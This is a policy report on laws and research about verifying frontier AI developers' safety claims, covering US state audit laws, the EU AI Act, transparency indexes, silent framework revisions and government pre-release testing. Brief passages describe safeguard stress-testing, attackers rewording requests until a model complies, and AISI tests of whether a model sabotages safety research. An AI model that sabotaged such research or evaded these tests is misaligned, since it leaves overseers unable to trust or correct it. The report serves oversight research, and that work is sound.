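SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organization (IVO). The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, so the first designations could come after that date. Applicants will have to demonstrate competence and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which should bring in technical knowledge but also gives the industry some influence over who examines it.

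An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, so it couldn't charge more for a favourable report. This removes only the crudest incentive to please a client. The agency will also have to decide how to treat help in kind, such as the OpenAI-funded credits that METR used when it investigated the Hugging Face hack.

A developer might hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers, or because an audit could help it in court. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed one of the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The IVO reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 doesn't require it to tell them what it found at any developer.

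AB 1405, which covers AI auditors in general, requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for what is being audited. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version lets them join as soon as the audit ends.

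AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. Readers of an audit need this information, but the law guarantees the report only to the audited company and doesn't require the company to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry's website. An auditor who breaks the rules risks removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy much of the law by following their profession's standards.

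*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813, which McNerney wrote, as a voluntary framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expected it to be the first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". For now, one California law requires developers to make checkable claims and two others cover who may check them, but none requires developers to have the claims checked.

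### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same revenue and computing thresholds, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical.

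New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The office can also issue regulations, including further publication requirements, without new legislation. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them.

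Large developers must also, in effect, register. Under Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its major owners. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information goes uncorrected. It will publish a list of the companies that have filed and divide its running costs among them. Because this levy is compulsory, a developer that dislikes the office's conclusions can't take its business elsewhere, as it could with a private auditor. But the RAISE Act doesn't provide for an audit or give the office a laboratory for testing models.

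### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, and the California committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the bill.

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53 almost word for word, including the thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or have it audited until a year later. The 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement and the size of the fines follow New York's law. The act also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can verify claims more easily.

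The annual audit sets the Illinois law apart. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the Act that covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Since the Act requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, the auditor has to compare the developer's conduct with the framework. The audit doesn't cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

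The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor still sees far more of the developer's paperwork than an outsider would, but the Act doesn't expressly mention testing the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, and a developer with something to hide could resist.

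In the report, the auditor must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied
- describe any material deviation, the reasons for it and how the developer could improve its processes
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority
- name the personnel involved and disclose their conflicts of interest
- explain the method and the kinds of information reviewed

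The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The Act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have one sometimes, but they didn't include an express right to demand it. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who knows what the developer removed.

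### One promise, from publication to audit

Suppose that in January 2028 a large developer publishes a framework promising that, before it releases any new model, independent virologists will spend four weeks testing whether the model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus. The developer also promises to hold back any model that gives more than a stated amount of help.

In May the company launches a model. Its transparency report summarises the risk assessment, states that outside experts took part and gives a result below the threshold. The report doesn't mention how much time the experts had, and readers can't find out.

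An auditor arrives in September and asks for the virologists' contract, the test logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. The auditor learns from them that the experts had nine days and tested a version from before the last round of training. The auditor judges this a material deviation, so the report has to describe it, include the company's explanation, such as a rival's launch, and recommend ways to avoid a repeat. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which could still be that the company had "substantially complied" with its obligations.

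If the company receives the report on 1 October, it has until 31 October to publish the summary and the redacted copy. It may black out virology details to protect public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redactions allows. Readers should still be able to learn that the test was shorter than promised.

The attorney general can then sue the company for failing to follow its framework. If the transparency report implied that the virologists had tested the version on sale, the attorney general can also allege a materially misleading statement. The company can defend itself against that claim by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. The Act provides no power to withdraw the model, which has now been on the market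 for five months.

Because the company made a specific promise, all four steps from claim to consequence work in this example, though slowly. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the experiment, so a badly designed test that the company carried out exactly as promised could pass the audit. The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a report on a model released in early 2028 might not appear until 2029.

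### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more developers than the American state laws and gives officials more power over them. It requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it and to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

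The Act only briefly describes how to do all this. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report describing its risks, tests and safeguards. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks have already been shown to be acceptable, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter for some time because there are few evaluators.

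Most of this material goes to the AI Office, not the public. The Code expects signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore learn less under the Act's safety duties than under California's SB 53, while the regulator learns more.

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can also evaluate a model itself. It may do so when a developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

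Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to tell how readily it will use them.

### Virginia, Congress and the United Kingdom

Virginia may be the next state to regulate auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend legislation. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a bill in early 2027. HB 797 places no duty on developers.

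Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's summary, a federal centre would license and discipline IVOs, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would have timely access to unredacted materials, records and personnel. Access to personnel would fill the Illinois Act's gap on interviews. The IVO would judge whether the developer had followed the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. The centre would receive the results and could refer them to the Attorney General.

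*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three federal proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

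British law doesn't require developers to publish a framework or to let AISI test their models.

### Cost and the shortage of auditors

In one of the few public estimates of cost, California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the auditor registry (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed that version. In the final law, registration fees cover the reasonable costs of running the scheme. Illinois and New York likewise charge their administrative costs to large developers, so taxpayers shouldn't have to pay much. Developers also pay for the audits Illinois requires, but only companies with revenue above $500 million must have them. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost the smallest of these companies 0.4% of its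 revenue.

A shortage of competent auditors is harder to solve with money. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups said the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. The trade groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the Assembly committee took their point seriously and concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and by what standards. It presented SB 813 as part of the remedy.

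The chamber then objected to the bill's plan for a seven-person commission to set AI standards for every industry, arguing that no seven people could know enough. Legislators dropped the commission and gave the work to the agency and its working groups. They also dropped the plan to publish two standards, a minimum for legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety, so IVOs will now propose their own benchmarks when they apply.

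MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But California's criteria for IVOs aren't due until the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry could open a year later. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for frontier AI. The first auditors will have to set much of their own standards while being paid by the companies they audit.

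### Duplication between states

Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws that developers must work through, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, argues that the laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the three states have adopted largely harmonised rules and developers release the same models everywhere.

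The statutes mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. One framework and one system card can satisfy all three states. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, although it must send the report to four authorities, two of them in Illinois. SB 813 instructs California's agency to accept existing audits, where practicable, if they meet its requirements, so a report written for Illinois could also be used in California.

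A developer can comply with Illinois's law by following a federal one, but only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. The Act doesn't let developers comply by following another state's law. This has little effect on developers so far, because no other state requires an audit. If Virginia or New York introduced an audit requirement with different auditor qualifications, a company might have to pay two firms to review the same documents.

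### Trade secrets

Developers worry that auditors and officials will leak valuable or dangerous information, and the laws address much of this concern. In all three states, companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois also controls auditors' note-taking and copying, and exempts their working papers from freedom of information requests.

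The greater risk now seems to be that a developer will redact an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret. The developer must explain the redaction and keep the original for at least five years, which should discourage the most blatant abuse. But the developer initially decides what to redact, and the Illinois Act doesn't require the auditor to comment on that decision.

A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, quoted by the California committee, would deal with this better. Independent evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, whereas under the Illinois Act the developer publishes the auditor's report. The evaluators would comment on whether the risk report's redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with its main conclusions. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns,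 including any about how the developer had treated them.

### Fines

The largest possible fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than a day's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, and less than an hour's revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year. The EU could fine the larger developer $300 million. In Illinois, the $1 million maximum also applies to a developer that doesn't have the audit done, so if an audit costs more than that, skipping the first one would be cheaper than paying for it.

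Defenders of the state laws can point out that the limit on fines applies to each violation. A company that broke several promises and then misrepresented them could face several fines, although the statutes don't explain how to count violations that continue for months. In New York and Illinois, each violation after the first can bring a fine of up to $3 million. California lets safety staff sue a developer that punishes them for whistleblowing, but none of the three laws lets members of the public sue over a false claim or a broken promise. California and Illinois expressly preserve rights under other laws, so somebody injured by a model could bring an ordinary claim and use a critical audit report as evidence. Damages, or the loss of a large customer, could easily exceed the fine.

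These replies are partly convincing, but they depend on other people reading the reports and acting on them. By the earlier calculation, a $1 million fine is too small to deter a company that gains $10 million by launching early, even if it is certain to be caught. The fines are better suited to making companies file their documents on time than to changing a decision about a valuable model.

### The laws compared

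The table gives the position in December 2026, with the date on which each set of duties begins.

| Law | What developers must publish | Who checks, and with what access | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Large developers: a framework, and transparency reports with risk results. Other frontier developers: basic facts about each model | No appointed checker; the attorney general enforces | The public sees the published documents; the state emergency office receives incident and internal-risk reports | $1 million per violation |
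| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (IVO criteria by 2028, registry by 2029) | Nothing | An IVO or registered auditor, if a company hires one; access depends on the contract | The audited company | For auditors: loss of IVO status or registration, and referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As under SB 53 | No auditor; a state office receives reports and can make further rules | The public sees the published documents; the state office receives incident and internal-risk reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
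| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audits 2028) | As under SB 53, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report | An independent auditor every year, with all materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The public, the state agency and the attorney general see the redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (August 2025; enforcement August 2026) | A summary of training content; signatories also publish safety summaries where necessary | External evaluators under the Code; the Commission or its experts, who can demand access to the model and source code | Mainly the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
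| US federal law | No comparable duty | Voluntary testing only | Depends on the agreement | None |
| United Kingdom | No comparable duty | Voluntary testing by AISI | Depends on the agreement | None |

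## Studies of what developers publish and what outsiders can check

A state can fine a developer for breaking its own commitments only if somebody can tell that it did. Several research teams have graded companies' documents against a fixed list of questions to try to measure how much outsiders can tell. The teams did not test models or inspect companies' private records for these studies.

### Stanford's transparency index

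The longest-running study began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored ten companies that develop foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on). Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and award a point for each adequate disclosure. In the third edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model, its tests and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

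Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell sharply after rising sharply the year before.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Questions | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
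| 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

*Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents the fall in average scores as a decline in transparency, but the averages alone don't justify that conclusion. Much of the 2024 rise came from letting companies submit their own reports, in which they published new information on about 17 questions each. The questions then became harder in 2025. For example, a company could once earn a point for almost any clear description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Reports compiled by the researchers also scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because a company can reveal things that no search would find. The companies that declined to take part may also have been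 more secretive anyway.

Comparing the same companies on the same questions gives better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower the second time. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. So some companies did become more secretive, but the 17-point drop in the average doesn't measure how much.

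Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its tests of safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test abilities, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

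A total score hides these differences, because a company earns as much for disclosing its water use as for making a risk test repeatable. It can also earn a point on some questions by explaining that a supplier holds the information. The researchers score whether a company disclosed something, without establishing whether the disclosure is true. IBM's 95 is therefore strong evidence of its openness but very little evidence about whether its models are safe.

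### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

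The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero.

A zero could mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies barely develop models and may have had few weights to protect. The researchers may also have missed something. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on six companies, it found relevant material that the human team had overlooked on an average of 13 questions per company. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues relied entirely on what companies said about themselves. Their study mostly shows how often the public can tell whether a company kept its word, although its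 title asks a different question.

Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this study and the transparency index, and the methods are similar, so the two don't independently confirm each other. But together they hint that outside scoring affects companies. By the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies had described how they guard against theft of their flagship model's weights, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies cover different companies, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The improvement was also in what companies published, and their security may have stayed the same.

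### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Companies can publish long safety documents that commit them to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published their reasoning and the passages they relied on, so a company that disagrees with a score can dispute it.

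The marks were low largely because the frameworks leave so much to the company's judgement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". Frameworks often say that the company "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, a commitment it could meet by discussing the step and deciding against it. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking a commitment.

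Companies could improve a lot by copying each other, even if it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies for each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, which includes audits and board oversight. The median there was 20%, and the best available practices would earn 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, although better governance needs no scientific breakthrough.

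The researchers work for SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management scheme they took their criteria from. Another organisation might have chosen different criteria or weights. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Their strongest evidence is that most frameworks contain few claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

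### Revisions that companies don't explain

Developers also revise their frameworks, so readers need to know which commitments have changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 framework versions from 12 developers and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

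Eight of the revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts didn't mention 118 of them at all. For another 134, they mentioned the general subject but not the direction or substance of the change. Zhu calculates two rates of "silent" revision from these figures:

- on the lenient reading, 118 ÷ 392, or 30%
- on the strict reading, (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%

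A further four revisions, all by xAI, came with no account of any kind.

Across all 12 revisions, companies materially altered 306 existing commitments, of which they weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230. On the strict reading, they made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that the people who write accounts of the changes may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

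Outsiders can use public documents alone to challenge a developer's claim. For example, Google DeepMind had set a danger threshold for models that substantially accelerate research and development, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It then replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", dropping the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that this threshold became vaguer, which contradicts the company's claim. Zhu doesn't report that the company corrected its announcement.

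An early version of OpenAI's framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version dropped that promise and kept only a clause that left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion. None of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the removal.

Zhu's study also covers the first months of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions completed before then and 67% for five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement. California asks companies to justify material changes, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for an explanation of how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet either requirement with a general explanation, and wants the law to require a list of every material change. A marked-up copy showing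 the changes would also work. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading.

Unannounced changes to a company's framework could undermine the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with the current version will not notice that the company dropped an inconvenient promise the month before.

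Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did much of the first round of coding, and Zhu then settled the doubtful cases. Other Claude models checked a sample, but no second person coded the documents independently. Their coding matched Zhu's 94% of the time on whether an account pointed to a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate full announcements from partial ones, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the rates fell to 20% and 49%.

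### Checking a single safety claim

IBM was the only company in the 2025 index whose risk tests outsiders could repeat. It reported how its Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct model scored on ATTAQ, a test of harmful outputs in seven categories. The scores ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception (higher is better).

| What a reader needs in order to repeat or challenge the claim | Did IBM provide it? |
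|---|---|
| The exact model version | Yes, though the index lists a later version, Granite 3.3, as IBM's flagship |
| A copy of the model | Yes, IBM releases Granite's weights |
| The test questions and the way the testers put them to the model | Yes, IBM released the prompts and code |
| The pass mark | Not in the results that Wan and colleagues reproduce |
| Results when the model runs inside other software | Not in the results that Wan and colleagues reproduce |

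A sceptic can rerun the test and dispute the 0.81, but the results don't show whether IBM considers that score good enough, or what score would have made it delay the model. Anthropic and OpenAI also published risk results in 2025, but they didn't release the code and prompts or the weights of their flagship models. An outsider who doubts their figures has to devise a similar test, and the company can then attribute any difference in results to differences between the tests.

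The software around a model can greatly change its safety test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models both directly and inside programs that organise their work. One program splits a task into parts, has the model handle each separately and then combines the answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, this lowered the rate of safe answers by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A score from direct testing might therefore not hold inside a customer's product. The paper proposes a standard table of results for different arrangements, which it says model cards lack.

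A longer report isn't necessarily easier to check. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 of these reports from nine developers, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Researchers have started to build tools that look for missing details. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes software that marks 12 features of a published safety test as present, partial or missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents published results in a common format. Neither tool can supply a pass mark if the developer didn't set one. *Evaluation Cards* leaves readers to decide whether a score is good enough, because the answer depends on the use and on local law.

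### What an ordinary account can reveal

Academics who can't repeat a developer's test can run their own, usually with black-box access. Any fault they find is strong evidence. For example, a single working recipe for a nerve agent would disprove a claim that the model never gives one.

A test that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some. Suppose a researcher sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model complied with one such request in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million harmful requests would still produce about 1,000 harmful answers. Attackers also keep rewording their requests until something works, rather than choosing them at random, so a low average failure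 rate may be a poor guide to what a determined person could get.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), was an influential early argument that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An outsider who sees a refusal usually can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. The developer may also change the model or the filter from week to week, so if a second researcher can't reproduce a fault, the first may have been mistaken or the company may have quietly fixed it.

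A later paper, *Position* (2026), makes a broader criticism in its subtitle, "Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands". This is right about claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability or tendency, since no finite set of conversations can rule one out. It is less persuasive about narrower claims. For example, anyone with an account can check a company's claim that its model refuses 98% of the requests in a published test.

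Researchers can study a model more thoroughly when its weights are public, because they can examine its internals and remove its safeguards themselves. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index released the weights of their flagship models. But three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30 points, and none of the three met the standard for publishing risk results at release. Researchers therefore have few safety claims from these three companies to compare their findings with.

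### Permission to look for faults

To find out whether a model will help with fraud, a researcher has to ask it to, so the company's monitoring software receives much the same messages that a fraudster would send. A company that enforces its terms of service can suspend the researcher's account halfway through a study, and fear of a lawsuit may stop some researchers from starting one or publishing the results.

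In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a suspension can stop their testing even without a legal threat. In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting faults, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a fault might affect. With such a system, a researcher who found a trick that worked on several companies' models wouldn't have to persuade each company separately.

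Adoption of these proposals appears to be uneven. Partly because of them, the 2025 index included a question on whether each company had published its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. The question is one of seven on monitoring after release. IBM earned all seven points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none, so at least one and at most nine of the 13 companies had published such a policy. The number that protect researchers may be lower, because the question covers only whether a policy is public, and a company could in theory earn the point with a policy that permits legal action against researchers. Five companies said that they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models.

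Developers reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect only people who follow established good practice and would still leave them liable for harm they cause. This would make it easier to tell researchers from criminals, though an unaffiliated hobbyist with a good idea might struggle to qualify. Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbours, as a way to learn things that companies don't disclose. However, a safe harbour only lets researchers test systems they can already access, and doesn't give them access to unreleased models or the records of a company's own tests.

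### Secrecy and tiered disclosure

Developers reply that more detail would help rivals and attackers. For 27 of the 100 questions in the 2025 index, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that it was withholding it to protect its competitive position. Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose information on 30 questions and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It said that details of its training data could help someone "poison" the data by planting harmful material in it. It also said that figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with other facts about the model, and might help attackers work out more about the model's design.

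These reasons justify some secrets better than others. They could support withholding details of how a model is trained, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the pass mark for a safety test, or whether the testers used the version now on sale. Test questions fall somewhere in between. Questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous, and any published question can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test.

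Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google described how they protect their weights, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Still, IBM's openness doesn't prove that every company could be as open. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a competitor might learn far more from the details of a larger, more expensive model.

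The usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which the public, vetted researchers and officials each see a different amount. Brundage and colleagues propose this for audit reports, and a developer could do something similar for a safety test. Everyone would see the model version, the number of questions, the set-up, the pass mark and the result. Researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement would also see the questions, except those about weapons, which only government specialists would see.

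Part of such a system exists in the EU, where companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office each revised framework within five business days. Zhu notes that the office could therefore calculate each signatory's rate of silent revision.

The public also needs to know who is in the inner tiers and whether they can speak up when a published claim is wrong. In the 2025 index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave outsiders specialised access to their models and roughly how many people had it.

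## What government testers have found and what developers changed

Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart are among the outsiders with the deepest access to frontier models. Both bodies have described some of their work since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said what they fixed as a result.

### How a government test runs

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement, such as the American institute's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a developer can still refuse a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused when AISI wanted to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

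Testers also have to choose which models to test. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2024 that it had focused in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. This makes sense if the aim is to spot new dangers early, but it gives lower priority to weaker models with poor safeguards. A test tied to a launch has to fit into the days or weeks between a model being nearly finished and its release, though some arrangements last longer. The institute worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, through two product launches.

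To measure a dangerous capability, government testers set a model tasks in areas such as hacking or biology. They prefer a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. To measure a safeguard, they turn it on and see how much effort it takes to get a forbidden answer. AISI also tests alignment by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by sabotaging safety research, and watching whether it does.

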